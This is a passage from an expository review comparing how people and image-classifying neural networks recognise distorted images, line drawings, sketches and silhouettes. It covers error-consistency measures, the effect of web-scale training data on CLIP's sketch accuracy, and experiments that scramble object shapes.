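# How people and vision models recognise distorted, incomplete and unfamiliar images

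## What is being compared, and how

Object recognition is the task of assigning the thing in an image to a category such as dog, chair or airplane. People do it quickly and with little effort, and they can usually do it even from a poor image, such as a silhouette, a few pen strokes or a photograph taken through snow. An image classifier is a computer program for the same task. For more than a decade, the best classifiers have been artificial neural networks, which learn from examples and have long matched or exceeded human accuracy on clear photographs. People and networks have often differed on distorted, incomplete and unfamiliar images, and psychologists, neuroscientists and engineers use such images to test whether machines recognise objects in anything like the way people do. The answer depends largely on which network is tested, how it was trained and how long people had to look at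 the images.

### From pixels to a label

A classifier network takes in a photograph as a grid of numbers, commonly 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each. It computes a score for every category on its list, using millions of adjustable numbers called weights. A function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1, and the category with the highest probability is the predicted label. Training means running batches of labelled images through the network and, after each batch, adjusting the weights slightly to make the correct labels more probable.

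A convolutional network (CNN) applies the same small filters across the whole image. A filter is a small grid of weights, say 3 by 3. At each position, the network multiplies the pixel values under the filter by its weights and adds the products. The resulting map has high values wherever the image contains the pattern that the filter matches, such as an edge at a certain angle. The next layer applies its own filters to those maps. The maps shrink from layer to layer, so a unit in a late layer depends on a large part of the image, though only through many local steps. A final layer computes the category scores from the last maps. ResNet-50, a 50-layer CNN used often in this literature, has this structure.

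A vision transformer cuts the image into patches, typically 16 by 16 pixels each, converts each patch into a list of numbers and adds a code for the patch's position. Then, for each patch, it computes a weight for every other patch and mixes in their numbers according to those weights, an operation called attention. After a dozen or more rounds of attention, a final layer computes the scores. Opposite corners of the image can affect each other in the first round, whereas in a CNN they can do so only after many layers. This does not guarantee that a trained transformer relies on an object's global shape, meaning its overall form and the arrangement of its parts, so that has to be tested.

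Vision-language models learn from images together with text. OpenAI's CLIP pairs an image network (a CNN in some versions, a transformer in others) with a text network, and each turns its input into a list of numbers of the same length. Training moves the list for an image towards the list for its own caption and away from the lists for other captions. To classify an image, researchers write a short description of each category, such as "a photo of a dog", and pick the category whose description has the list closest to the image's. Many later models instead feed the image's numbers into a large language model, which generates the answer as text.

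### Training sets, and images outside them

For years, the standard training set for classifiers was ImageNet, which has about 1.2 million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories. Many of the categories are narrow, and over a hundred are breeds of dog. Web-scale models learn from hundreds of millions or billions of images collected from the web. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, tested 52 networks whose training sets ranged from about 1 million to 940 million images. Training set size affected accuracy on distorted images more than any refinement of architecture did, a result they called intellectually disappointing.

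Researchers call an image out-of-distribution (OOD) when it differs systematically from the images a model was trained on. The same image can therefore be OOD for one model but not another. For example, a grainy picture is OOD for a network trained on clean photographs, but not for one trained on grainy photographs. It is harder to tell which images are OOD for web-scale models, because outsiders often cannot inspect the training set. Geirhos and colleagues thought CLIP's training set probably included plenty of greyscale and low-contrast pictures, but was unlikely to include many of the stranger distortions they tested.

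The term "out-of-distribution" is even harder to apply to people, since nobody has a list of what a person has seen. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, propose using difficulty for people instead. They take people's accuracy on undistorted images as the reference and measure how far accuracy under a given distortion falls below it, in units of the reference's standard deviation (after a logit transformation, which stretches the scale near 0 and 1). The resulting scores fall into four groups, and the lowest group coincides with the conditions in which people scored at chance. Xu and colleagues sensibly drop that group, because when people are only guessing, there is no human pattern of errors for a model to match. But the score measures difficulty, not novelty, so a bizarre image that everyone names immediately counts as hardly out-of-distribution.

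Researchers usually test on OOD images to expose shortcuts, which are cues that predict the label in the training images but fail under other conditions. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020), in *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, found one in images they had made themselves. The task was to tell whether a picture of scattered line segments contained a closed outline. They expected networks to find this hard, since it seems to require following a line all the way round. After training on such pictures, ResNet-50 scored 99.95%, against 88.39% for people, but it dropped to about chance when they altered the thickness or colour of the lines. A second network, restricted to patches of 33 by 33 pixels and so unable to follow any long line, still reached nearly 90% on the original pictures. It could exploit an oversight in the design, because an open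 outline often ended in a short edge and none of the distracting lines had edges that short. ResNet-50 seems not to have relied much on that cue, since it still worked when the distractors had short edges too, and what it did use remained unclear.

### The 16-category task

People can't be expected to choose among ImageNet's 1,000 labels, because few can tell a hundred breeds of dog apart. *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) introduced a test that much later work has copied, in which people and models assign each image to one of 16 everyday categories. Five are animals (dog, cat, bird, bear and elephant), five are vehicles (car, truck, bicycle, boat and airplane) and six are household objects (chair, clock, bottle, knife, oven and keyboard).

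The human observer sits in a dark room with their chin on a rest. A small square appears for 300 milliseconds to fix the gaze, followed by the image for 200 milliseconds and a pattern of noise for another 200. A grid of 16 icons then appears for 1.5 seconds, and the observer clicks on one, guessing if necessary. Trials without a click, about 2% of the total, count as errors.

The noise pattern is a backward mask, a second pattern shown just after an image to cut short its processing. In the brain, later stages of vision feed back to earlier ones, and this recurrent processing takes time, whereas a standard CNN or vision transformer makes a single forward pass. The mask is meant to limit people to something comparable, which is the reason Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018) give for using it in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. No one can switch feedback off completely,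 so "feedforward" human vision in these experiments is an approximation.

The model's 1,000 probabilities, one for each ImageNet category, have to be converted into one of 16 answers. WordNet, a database that records, for example, that a tabby cat is a kind of cat, is used to match the ImageNet categories to the 16. In the 2021 version, 227 ImageNet categories fall under the 16, and the rest are ignored. The 2018 experiments added up the probabilities within each of the 16 categories, while the 2021 experiments averaged them, and this choice can change the answer. Suppose a network spreads a probability of 0.2 evenly over 100 breeds of dog and gives 0.1 to the only label in another category. Adding gives "dog", by 0.2 to 0.1, while averaging gives the other category, by 0.1 to 0.002. Averaging is better justified because the 16 categories are equally likely in the experiment. If all 1,000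 labels start out equally likely, a category with 100 labels starts out 100 times as likely as a category with one, and dividing each sum by the number of labels corrects for this.

In 2018 different observers saw different images, which is good enough for measuring accuracy. For the 2021 study, Geirhos and colleagues combined new data with datasets from earlier work, for a total of 85,120 trials from 90 observers. Several people judged the same images, which is needed to test whether people and models fail on the same ones.

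### Equal accuracy, different errors

Two observers can each get 80% right and fail on entirely different images, which suggests that they rely on different cues. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, therefore adapted a statistic from the social sciences, Cohen's kappa, and named the result error consistency. It measures how far two observers err on the same images, beyond what their accuracies alone would produce:

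$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{expected agreement}}{1 - \text{expected agreement}}$$

Agreement here means that both observers are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are $p_1$ and $p_2$ and their errors are independent, the expected agreement is $p_1p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$. Take accuracies of 0.8 and 0.7. The expected agreement is 0.56 + 0.06 = 0.62. If the two in fact agree on 0.75 of the images, κ is 0.13 divided by 0.38, or about 0.34. With 200 images the counts would be these:

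| Outcome | Observed | Expected if errors are independent |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 125 | 112 |
| Only the first right | 35 | 48 |
| Only the second right | 15 | 28 |
| Both wrong | 25 | 12 |

So the two share about twice as many errors as expected by chance. A κ of 0 means no more overlap than chance, and a negative κ means that they tend to fail on different images. Correcting for chance matters most when accuracy is high. Two observers who are each 95% correct must agree on at least 90% of images even if they never share an error, and κ is then slightly below zero.

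Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann measured error consistency for sixteen ImageNet-trained CNNs. The networks agreed with one another more closely than people agreed with other people, but on two of the three kinds of altered image, their agreement with people was barely above chance. In the 2021 data, higher accuracy again did not always mean higher error consistency with people. Noisy Student, a CNN whose training included 300 million web images, had the highest accuracy of all the models on the distorted images, 0.829, but an error consistency with people of only 0.169. CLIP was less accurate, at 0.708, but had the highest error consistency with people, 0.281.

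Shared shortcuts may explain why such different networks make similar errors. If so, training data should matter more than architecture, which Geirhos and colleagues tested. On images reduced to their edges, ResNet-50 and an older CNN called VGG-16, both trained on ImageNet, had a κ of 0.68. Two ResNet-50 networks, one trained on ImageNet and the other on ImageNet images repainted in the styles of paintings, had a κ of 0.10. On silhouettes, however, the first pair had a κ of 0.71 and the second 0.67, so shared shortcuts do not explain all the results.

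A κ between a model and a person is hard to interpret without knowing the κ between two people. In *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), a study of how vision models group separate elements into wholes, κ averaged 0.489 across the 45 pairs among ten human observers but ranged from 0.150 to 0.812. On the 2021 data, people still agree with each other more than any model agrees with them, and Xu and colleagues describe human agreement as a ceiling that no model approaches. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) recomputes the 2021 scores with confidence intervals and finds the same human lead. It also shows that the models' intervals overlap, so a ranking of models by κ is not very reliable, and the contrast between CLIP and Noisy Student is safer to use as an illustration than as a finding about those two models.

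κ also ignores which wrong answer each observer gives. If one observer calls a cat a dog and the other calls it a truck, κ counts this as agreement because both are wrong. Xu and colleagues add a second score for how often two observers who both err give the same wrong answer. Similar errors are necessary but not sufficient for a similar strategy, so even perfect agreement would not establish that two observers use the same method. Two sorting programs, for example, can return identical lists by different procedures.

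### Fair conditions

A difference in scores may also come from the test. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, borrows a distinction from linguistics and developmental psychology between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does when tested. Infants drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, yet they stare longer at an object that floats without support, so their poor motor control had hidden what they knew. A fairer test can also confirm that a difference is real. Chimpanzees lack the vocal tract for English, so researchers taught a chimpanzee sign language instead, but he never acquired its grammar. To compare people and machines, Firestone recommends imposing human limits on the machine or machine limits on people, or, where neither is possible, giving each a task suited to it.

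The clearest difference between the human and model tests is viewing time. People saw each image for 200 milliseconds, a limit that has no equivalent for a network. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that people might well do better with a longer look, so a model that beats people on the 16-category task has beaten them only under that time limit.

The answer format also affects the comparison. A person free to describe a picture can say that it looks like a crossword puzzle but isn't one, while an ImageNet network must pick a label. Giving both the same 16 options removes this difference but makes some hard images easier to guess. Instructions are harder to match, because a standard classifier takes none and its training alone determines which property of an image it reports. The observers in the 2021 study named all 16 categories aloud, did 320 practice trials with feedback and were told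 to guess when unsure. People also tire, so the sessions included breaks.

In many of the 2018 experiments, people saw images of 256 by 256 pixels, whereas the networks took 224 by 224. The 2021 study cropped all images to the smaller size. Even when the files are identical, the inputs differ, because the network receives the exact pixel values while a person views the image on a screen, with eyes that are sharp only near the centre of gaze.

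Funke and colleagues put aligning the conditions second on a checklist of five. The other four are to isolate the property under study from everything else that differs between the two systems, to separate mechanisms that a task requires from those that are only sufficient for it, to test whether a result holds outside its original set-up, and to avoid assuming that the machine solves a task the way people do. Aligning the conditions can overturn a conclusion, as it did in a dispute over how small a crop of a photograph can be before recognition drops sharply.

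An experiment by Funke and colleagues shows how hard their own advice is to follow. Firestone had argued that one difference between people and CNNs remained after every allowance for fairness. CNNs failed to learn whether two abstract shapes were the same or different, which people find trivial. That claim was based on small networks, with up to six layers. Funke and colleagues took a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet and trained it on 28,000 example images, after which it reached high accuracy on all the same-different problems. With only 1,000 examples it did worse on those problems than on spatial ones, but that is weak evidence about architecture, because people come to the test after a lifetime of looking. The result shows that a network of the same broad type can learn the task, but it doesn't quite refute Firestone, because the networks he discussed did fail. "Competence" can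 mean what a trained network can do or what its architecture can learn, and experiments that retrain a network before testing it again provide evidence about the second.

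## Line drawings and sketches

A line drawing leaves out colour, shading and nearly all texture. A sketch leaves out more, and often distorts the proportions too. People have little trouble recognising either. Norman (2020) shows a cat that is still recognisable after the image has lost 99.998% of its original information. Psychologists have long argued over whether people have to learn this skill, as they learn to read, or whether it comes with ordinary sight. Researchers now have much the same argument about neural networks, but they can control what a network is trained on.

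### Recognition without lessons

Hochberg and Brooks (1962), in *Pictorial Recognition as an Unlearned Ability*, studied one boy. From his birth, his parents taught him the names of toys and other solid objects but never named a picture in his hearing, and they tried to keep pictures away from him. He still often passed a Japanese print on a wall, saw billboards from the road, and six times came across a picture book or glimpsed the label on a jar of baby food. At 19 months he saw a horse on the television in the next room and cried "dog", and at about the same time he pointed to the babies on a transfer on his high chair and said "baby". Testing began then because his parents could hardly keep ignoring such remarks.

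The boy saw 21 cards with line drawings and photographs. With one exception, he saw the drawing of an object before any photograph of it, so he could not use the photograph to work out the drawing. Two judges who had not been in the room first listened to recordings of him naming the real objects, to get used to his pronunciation. They then tried to identify the object on each card from the test recordings, knowing only that eight names could occur, in any order and any number of times. Hochberg and Brooks counted only the line drawings that both judges got right, and put the probability of a chance result well below 0.01. The recordings were messy, though. One "shoe" may have been "thank you", and in a second test a month later the boy answered a picture of a car with his sister's name because she had just walked in.

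One child is enough to refute the claim that nobody can recognise a drawing without instruction, but not to show how common the ability is. The child had also seen some pictures, so the study doesn't show what a child who had seen none would do. Hochberg and Brooks concede this, though they doubt that it matters. They had no comparison child who grew up with picture books, so the study doesn't measure what ordinary exposure adds.

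Other researchers looked for adults with little experience of pictures. Deregowski (1972), in *Pictorial Perception and Culture*, concluded from experiments in Africa that perceiving pictures takes some form of learning. That conclusion depends heavily on what counts as perceiving a picture. Hochberg and Brooks had already pointed out that an earlier African study by Hudson tested where people located things in pictured space, which a person can get wrong while naming every object correctly. Kennedy (1974), in *A Psychology of Picture Perception*, objected to the testing conditions too, since some of Deregowski's subjects thought that jobs depended on their answers. Kennedy also cites work from 1937 in which Nigerian peoples with very different cultures had little difficulty with photographs. With Abraham Ross, he later showed outline drawings to the Songe of Papua New Guinea, who had no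 tradition of making pictures, and reported in 1975 that they could identify familiar things in them. Such studies test more people than a study of one child, but there is no record of which pictures those people had seen. Success is also stronger evidence than failure in these studies, because nerves or a misunderstood question can cause a failure but are unlikely to cause a success.

### How fast people name a drawing

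People name nearly all clear drawings correctly, so accuracy can't show whether drawings take more effort to recognise than photographs. In 1988, Irving Biederman and Ginny Ju found no systematic difference in how long people took to name objects in colour photographs and in simple line drawings. According to *Biederman's Recognition-by-Components (RBC) Theory of Image Recognition* (Koralus, 2008), people named the photographs 11 milliseconds faster, but with 3.9% more errors. Colour did not help even with objects that have a characteristic colour.

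The choice of objects may explain part of this. In *Color Improves Object Recognition in Normal and Low Vision*, Wurm, Legge and colleagues (1993) point out that 25 of the 29 were man-made objects with definite shapes, such as cameras and hairdryers. They add that a drawing already marks the edges, which the viewer of a photograph has to find, so any benefit of colour may only have offset the time this took. Their own experiments avoided this problem by comparing colour images of foods with grey versions matched in brightness pixel by pixel. People named the foods faster in colour. Surprisingly, the gain was no larger for foods that are easy to identify by colour, which led Wurm and colleagues to suspect that colour helps at an early, sensory stage rather than by prompting memory.

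Bonin, Méot and colleagues (2017) showed people three versions of the same drawings, and people began writing the names sooner for coloured drawings than for plain outlines. However, *Effect of surface characteristics and style of production on naming and verification* (1991) found no significant advantage for photographs over drawings when people only had to verify what a picture showed. Biederman and Ju's result therefore seems to hold for cameras and hairdryers but does not extend to fruit and vegetables. Even for cameras, equal speed does not prove that people process drawings and photographs in the same way.

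### Why lines can stand for edges

Real objects have no lines around them. At the edge of a cup, one surface stops and another begins, usually with a different brightness or colour on each side, while a pen line is a thin dark stripe with the same white paper on both sides. The usual explanation for why people can still recognise line drawings is that early vision responds to abrupt changes whatever their cause, and a pen line creates a change where the object's edge would have. Hochberg and Brooks inferred that people have an unlearned tendency to respond to lines on paper as they have learned to respond to the edges of surfaces.

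Drawings also preserve the points where edges meet. *Effective signaling of surface boundaries by L-vertices*, by Vessel, Biederman and colleagues, describes a corner where two contours end together as highly reliable evidence that a surface ends there. Brain imaging provides some support too. Ohio State University's *What's In A Simple Line Drawing?* (2011) reports that line drawings of beaches, streets and forests evoked nearly the same patterns of brain activity as colour photographs, though these were whole scenes and not single objects.

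*Recognition-by-Components* (Biederman, 1987) bases a theory of object recognition on edges. The visual system first extracts edges from the image, producing something like a line drawing. It then detects properties of those edges that are unlikely to be accidents of viewpoint, such as being straight, parallel or symmetrical, or ending at a common point. Meanwhile it divides the object into parts at deep concavities, for example where a handle joins a cup. It classifies each part as one of at most 36 simple volumes, called geons, which include blocks, cylinders, wedges and cones. Finally it compares the geons and their arrangement with descriptions in memory. Arrangement matters because the same geons can make different objects. A curved handle on the side of a cylinder makes a cup, and one on the top makes a pail. Two or three geons are usually enough for quick recognition. If the theory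 is right, it would help explain why people name objects equally fast in photographs and line drawings.

The main objection is that geons are too coarse. People easily tell an apple from a pear, or one friend's dog from another's, even though a description in geons would be much the same for both. Potatoes and berries hardly break down into geons. Biederman limited his claim to the first, rapid categorisation of single, countable objects. He supposed that people recognise sand and water mainly by texture and colour, and he allowed that a hairbrush or a keyboard needs a description of its texture as well. These limits make the theory easier to defend, but they exclude much of what people recognise. The theory also relies on edge extraction as its first stage, and Biederman admitted that nobody had yet built an edge extractor as good as the human one.

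### Where a photograph-trained network fails

CNNs trained on ImageNet could recognise photographs but were poor at recognising drawings. A network that worked from edges to geons would have learned to recognise both at the same time. In *The representation of object drawings and sketches in deep convolutional neural networks*, Singer, Seeliger and Hebart (2020) showed 42 objects as photographs cut out from their backgrounds, as line drawings and as much simplified sketches. They asked 480 people online to name the objects, and each person saw only one version. People were close to perfect on all three versions and only slightly worse on sketches. The CNN VGG-16 did well on the photographs and poorly on the drawings and sketches.

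Singer and colleagues compared the network's layers to find where the problem began. For each layer, they recorded the pattern of activity that every object produced and computed how much each pair of patterns differed. This gave separate tables of differences for photographs, drawings and sketches. When two tables rank the pairs in a similar order, the layer arranges the objects in a similar way for both kinds of picture. The tables for photographs and drawings matched surprisingly well in the middle layers, but the match dropped sharply after the fourth of the network's five pooling layers, which shrink the maps. The match between drawings and sketches kept improving almost to the last layer. The late layers may respond to something drawings and sketches share, perhaps just their lack of texture.

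If the middle layers already process a drawing much like a photograph, retraining only the late layers should be enough. Singer and colleagues froze everything up to the fourth pooling layer and fine-tuned the rest, continuing its training on ImageNet-Sketch, which has about 50 drawings per ImageNet category, gathered through Google image search. Afterwards the network did about as well on drawings as on photographs, but it remained poor on sketches. A VGG-16 trained on ImageNet images in painting styles had also improved on drawings but not on sketches.

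So the features the network learned from photographs were good enough for drawings, and its errors came from how the late layers turned those features into labels. The cause is less clear for sketches. Singer and colleagues suspect that the network represents global shape poorly, but they acknowledge that fine-tuning on more abstract sketches might have worked. The study also covers only one network and 42 objects.

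### Web-scale models and the drawings they trained on

Models trained on web-scale data score much higher on ImageNet-Sketch than comparable models trained on ImageNet. A small vision-transformer version of CLIP reached 42.3%, and the same design trained on LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned web images, reached 49.4%. An ImageNet-trained network with similar accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs would get about 14%. These figures are for small models and date from 2023 or earlier, so they don't represent the current record.

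The jump may have come from CLIP learning something general about objects that carries over to drawings, or from its having seen a lot of drawings in training. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) found near-duplicates of 3.1% of the ImageNet-Sketch images in LAION-400M, against 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. CLIP correctly classified up to 69% of the sketches with a duplicate in its training data, but only 35% of those with no similar image there.

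Mayilvahanan and colleagues then removed the training images most similar to the test sketches and trained CLIP again from scratch. They started with about 200 million deduplicated LAION images and added the ImageNet training photographs. Using a separate CLIP model to measure similarity, they found the ImageNet training image closest to each test sketch and deleted every LAION image that was closer still. The web data was then no closer to the test than ImageNet is. This removed 8.3 million images and lowered accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch from 50.2% to 44.8%, still about 30 points above the 14% expected of an ImageNet-trained network. CLIP therefore kept most of its effective robustness, which is accuracy beyond what the score on the original test predicts. They concluded that similar training images were one factor in this robustness but not the main one.

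The researchers recognised that CLIP could still learn what sketches look like in general. If the test contained a sketch of a dog, the procedure deleted similar dog sketches from the training data but left sketches of cats and chairs. To rule this out, they would have had to delete every sketch, and in 2023 they considered the category too vague for that.

For *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the 2023 study, labelled 19,000 LAION images and 12,000 test images by hand. An image counted as natural if it kept fine texture and as a rendition if its textures were flat or simplified, as in most drawings, paintings and clip art. Mixed cases went into a third class. The researchers then trained classifiers on these labels, set them strictly enough that about 98% of the images classified as natural were natural,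 and used them to build LAION-Natural, a dataset of 57 million images. Using the same classifiers, they found that at least 6.4% of the images in the 2023 study's pruned data, more than 11 million, were still renditions.

They trained CLIP on LAION-Natural and on two other sets of the same size, and tested each model on natural images and on renditions. The rendition score is an average over seven test sets, one of them ImageNet-Sketch, after the removal of images that did not belong:

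| Training set (57 million images) | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random LAION images | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| LAION-Natural with 13 million images swapped for renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |

Without renditions in training, CLIP lost more than half its accuracy on them and none on natural images. Putting back renditions alone restored the score (last row), so the absence of the many mixed images that the strict classifier had also removed does not explain the loss. The proportion lost stayed about the same as the training set grew from 4 million to 57 million images. Mayilvahanan and colleagues reasonably expect it to hold for larger sets, though many web-scale models train on far more images.

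The two studies are compatible. CLIP's accuracy falls only a little when it is trained without the sketches most like the test images, but a lot when it is trained without any renditions, so it probably applies what it learns from sketches of some objects to sketches of others. It learns much less about recognising sketches from photographs alone. Photographs still help, since models that started with more of them needed far fewer renditions to reach the same score. But CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch is mostly not evidence that it can recognise a kind of picture it has never seen. The same doubt applies to tests with blur or noise, because the web also contains blurred and noisy images.

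Training on LAION-Natural is the closest a network has come to the upbringing of Hochberg and Brooks's boy, who knew solid objects and could recognise outline drawings of them without being taught. The parallel is loose, because the boy had only a handful of familiar names to choose from, while CLIP had hundreds, and because he had seen a few pictures without hearing them named. A closer match would be a network that saw some drawings without captions, since every rendition in CLIP's training data had one.

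## Silhouettes and rearranged shapes

A silhouette is an object's outline filled with a single colour, usually black. It leaves out texture, shading, the background and any detail inside the object, such as an eye or a seam. It keeps the object's global shape, along with local features of the contour, such as the curve of a horn or the straight edge of a blade. Singer and colleagues suspected that their network failed on sketches because it represented global shape poorly. Silhouettes could help to check this, but a correct answer wouldn't show that the network used the whole shape, because it might have relied on one distinctive piece of contour. Much of the research since 2018 has tried to distinguish networks' use of global shape from their use of local features.

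### Which silhouettes people can name

How well people recognise silhouettes depends heavily on which objects and views the experimenter picks. A teapot's silhouette shows both the spout and the handle from the side, but it is little more than a blob when the spout points at the viewer. An orange and a tennis ball have the same round silhouette from every angle.

In *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity*, Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck (2016) showed people drawings of 61 everyday objects from a standard set, in colour, in grey and as silhouettes. Ten people saw each version. Each picture appeared for 100 milliseconds, and people then chose its name from a list of 657. Their answers were nearly perfect for the colour drawings, slightly worse for the grey ones and considerably worse for the silhouettes.

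The task was easier for the ten students in a later experiment, reported in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* (Baker, Lu and colleagues, 2018). They saw each silhouette for a full second and wrote the right name for 97% of the intact ones. The longer viewing time probably helped, and so did the choice of objects, since people who draw silhouettes for the web tend to draw things with a recognisable outline.

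People can still recognise an object from its outline when the exact path of the contour changes, as long as the main bends keep their positions relative to one another. Baker and colleagues describe a classic demonstration by the psychologist Fred Attneave, in which a drawing of a cat was still easy to recognise after he replaced the curves between these bends with straight lines.

### The first results with networks

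Kubilius and colleagues showed their 61 objects to three CNNs trained on ImageNet photographs. The networks correctly named 80 to 90% of the colour drawings, and the best, GoogLeNet, matched the human score. The networks' accuracy fell by about 15 points for grey drawings and by about another 30 for silhouettes, to roughly 40%, which is still far above chance. GoogLeNet tended to recognise the silhouettes that people also found easy. Kubilius and colleagues concluded that the networks had learned abstract representations of shape.

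Some of the errors fit that conclusion, such as "grasshopper" for a bee, but others don't, such as "whistle" for a lion. Kubilius and colleagues suggested that photographs of lions nearly always include savannah, so a network may learn to depend on the grass.

Another of their experiments used nine invented shapes that varied in proportions (tall, square or wide) and contour (spiky, smooth or blocky). People judged shapes to be similar when they had the same kind of contour, whatever their proportions. The upper layers of the networks grouped the shapes in the same way, while simpler models mostly grouped them by proportions. This is good evidence that the networks picked up something people also use to judge similarity. But spikes and smooth curves are local features, so a network with no representation of the whole shape could produce the same grouping.

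Baker and colleagues were much less impressed by what networks could do with shape. They tested AlexNet, an eight-layer CNN from 2012, and VGG-19, a slightly deeper relative of VGG-16, on several kinds of image that people recognise by shape. VGG-19 did better, with these results:

| Images | Correct label ranked first | Correct label among the first five |
|---|---|---|
| 40 silhouettes filled with another object's texture | 5 | 8 |
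| 20 photographs of glass figurines | 0 | 2 |
| 40 outline drawings | 0 | 2 |
| 40 plain black silhouettes | 12 | 20 |

The images in the first row included a camel with a zebra's coat and an airplane covered in otter fur. "Correct" in that row means the label of the shape. The texture's label did no better, ranking first for only 4 of the 40 images, so the network's top label usually matched neither the shape nor the texture. Its top three labels for the furry airplane were "hatchet", "nail" and "hook". The shape's label ranked 209th out of 1,000 on average, although people in pilot tests named the shapes easily.

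The difference between people and networks on such images persists in networks newer than VGG-19. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (2026) used computer-generated objects with borrowed textures. When the outer contour was the only cue to shape, people identified the shape in 87% of trials and five well-performing networks did so in 35%. Only the people were told to name the shape, but that can't account for the whole gap, because the networks would reach only 61% even if every answer that matched either the shape or the texture counted as correct.

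The network identified half of the 40 plain black silhouettes correctly, so it must have used the contour, which was the only thing that differed between them. Colour also affected its answers, in a way it wouldn't for a person. The network got only 7 of the same figures right in white on black, and 9 in red on white. It labelled the cannon correctly in black, but when the cannon was red, its first five labels included "fire engine".

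VGG-19 also got more of the man-made objects right (13 of 20) than the animals (7 of 20). Baker and colleagues explained this with the local contour feature hypothesis, which says that the network uses pieces of an object's contour but not its overall shape. A trombone has long thin tubes, and a hammer has a claw that few other things have. Most four-legged animals have much the same pieces of contour and differ mainly in proportions, such as the length of the neck relative to the body. A network that used only the pieces would therefore do well with trombones and badly with bears. For a bear drawn with simplified, mostly straight edges, VGG-19 gave "warplane", "stretcher" and "studio couch", which all have straight edges but don't look like a bear overall.

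When Baker and colleagues turned their 40 silhouettes into outlines, the number correct dropped from 20 to 3. VGG-19 may have failed on these outlines for a different reason. People see a closed line as the border of the area inside it, but a CNN has no obvious way to assign a line to one side or the other. Some of VGG-19's wrong labels, such as "hook" and "safety pin", name thin, bent things, as if the line itself were the object. "Envelope" was among the first five labels for 19 of the 40 drawings, probably because photographs of envelopes show dark marks on white paper.

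By 2026 this failure was no longer typical. University of Auckland's *Blindspots in AI vision revealed in study* (2026) describes a project that gave AI systems tests a neurologist might give a stroke patient. The systems recognised easy items, such as the outline of a banana and the silhouette of a bear, despite the missing detail, but had difficulty with other items.

### Scrambling the parts

To test their hypothesis, Baker and colleagues took six silhouettes that VGG-19 classified correctly: a camel, a hammer, a microphone, a warplane, a shirt and a violin. They rearranged the parts of each object to destroy its overall shape while keeping most of the local edges. The network's top five labels still included the correct one for every object except the shirt, which it labelled "sweatshirt". People named 28% of the scrambled figures (averaged across the six objects) when they saw them for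 one second, and 37% when they could look as long as they liked.

In the second half of the test, Baker and colleagues instead added a sawtooth edge to the same six silhouettes, which changed the local contour throughout but kept the overall shape. People had no difficulty recognising them, but VGG-19 could no longer classify them correctly.

These two results don't fully support Baker and colleagues' conclusion that the networks "have no access to global object shapes". There were only six images, and the network got five attempts at each, while a person wrote down one name. The correct label also had a probability 2.26 times as high, on average, for the intact silhouettes as for the scrambled ones, so scrambling had some effect. And a sawtooth edge adds local features as well as removing them. A network might represent a camel's global shape well and still go wrong because the tiny corners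 pushed it towards another label.

Baker, Lu and colleagues (2020) addressed some of these objections in *Local Features and Global Shape Information in Object Classification* by retraining the networks on a much simpler task, telling circles from squares. They then tested the networks on large squares made of small curved pieces and large circles made of small corners. The networks classified these shapes by their pieces, so they labelled a square made of curves as a circle. The next experiment trained them on circles and squares made of many kinds of piece, so that the pieces no longer predicted the answer. The networks then gave many more answers that matched the overall shape, but further tests still found no sensitivity to how the pieces were arranged. This is stronger evidence than the six silhouettes because the training favoured using the arrangement, and the networks still reached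 the answer some other way.

### Why an unchanged score is a bad sign

The largest test of this kind, reported in *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape perception* (Baker and Elder, 2022), used animal silhouettes. Baker and Elder made a second version of each silhouette that disrupted the animal's configuration but kept its local features. They called the altered animals Frankensteins, which York University, where Elder works, described in its announcement as objects taken apart and put back together wrongly. Rearranging the animals lowered human accuracy but not the accuracy of the networks.

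With most of the distorted images in this field, a network that keeps its accuracy has done well, because the distortion doesn't change the right answer. A photograph of a dog still shows a dog when snow is added to it. A rearranged bear is different, because the arrangement was part of what made it look like a bear. Suppose a network classifies 70% of intact silhouettes correctly. If some of those answers depended on where the head was in relation to the legs, moving the head should lower the score. If the score stays at 70%, the answers evidently depended on features that the rearrangement preserved, which here are local pieces of contour.

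The inference holds only if the network classifies the intact silhouettes reasonably well, because a network that was guessing would also show no change when the shapes are rearranged. It also applies only to the labels, since a network could encode the arrangement in its middle layers without using it to choose a category.

Baker and Elder tried several changes to training and architecture that were meant to make networks more like the brain, but none made the networks sensitive to how a shape's parts were arranged. None of the networks accurately predicted people's answers on individual trials either. Baker and Elder suspected that the task was the cause, because a network can often name a category from local features. They speculated that a network would have to learn a wider range of tasks to represent the whole shape.

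Tests on ordinary photographs support the same conclusion, at least for ResNet-50. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025), photographs were cut into square patches and the patches shuffled. ResNet-50 kept 83% of its accuracy with large patches, which break up the global shape but leave sizeable pieces of the object whole. It kept 28% with small patches, which also destroy local shape. So this network needs pieces of a certain size, but they mostly don't have to be in the right places.

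### Two objects from the same patches

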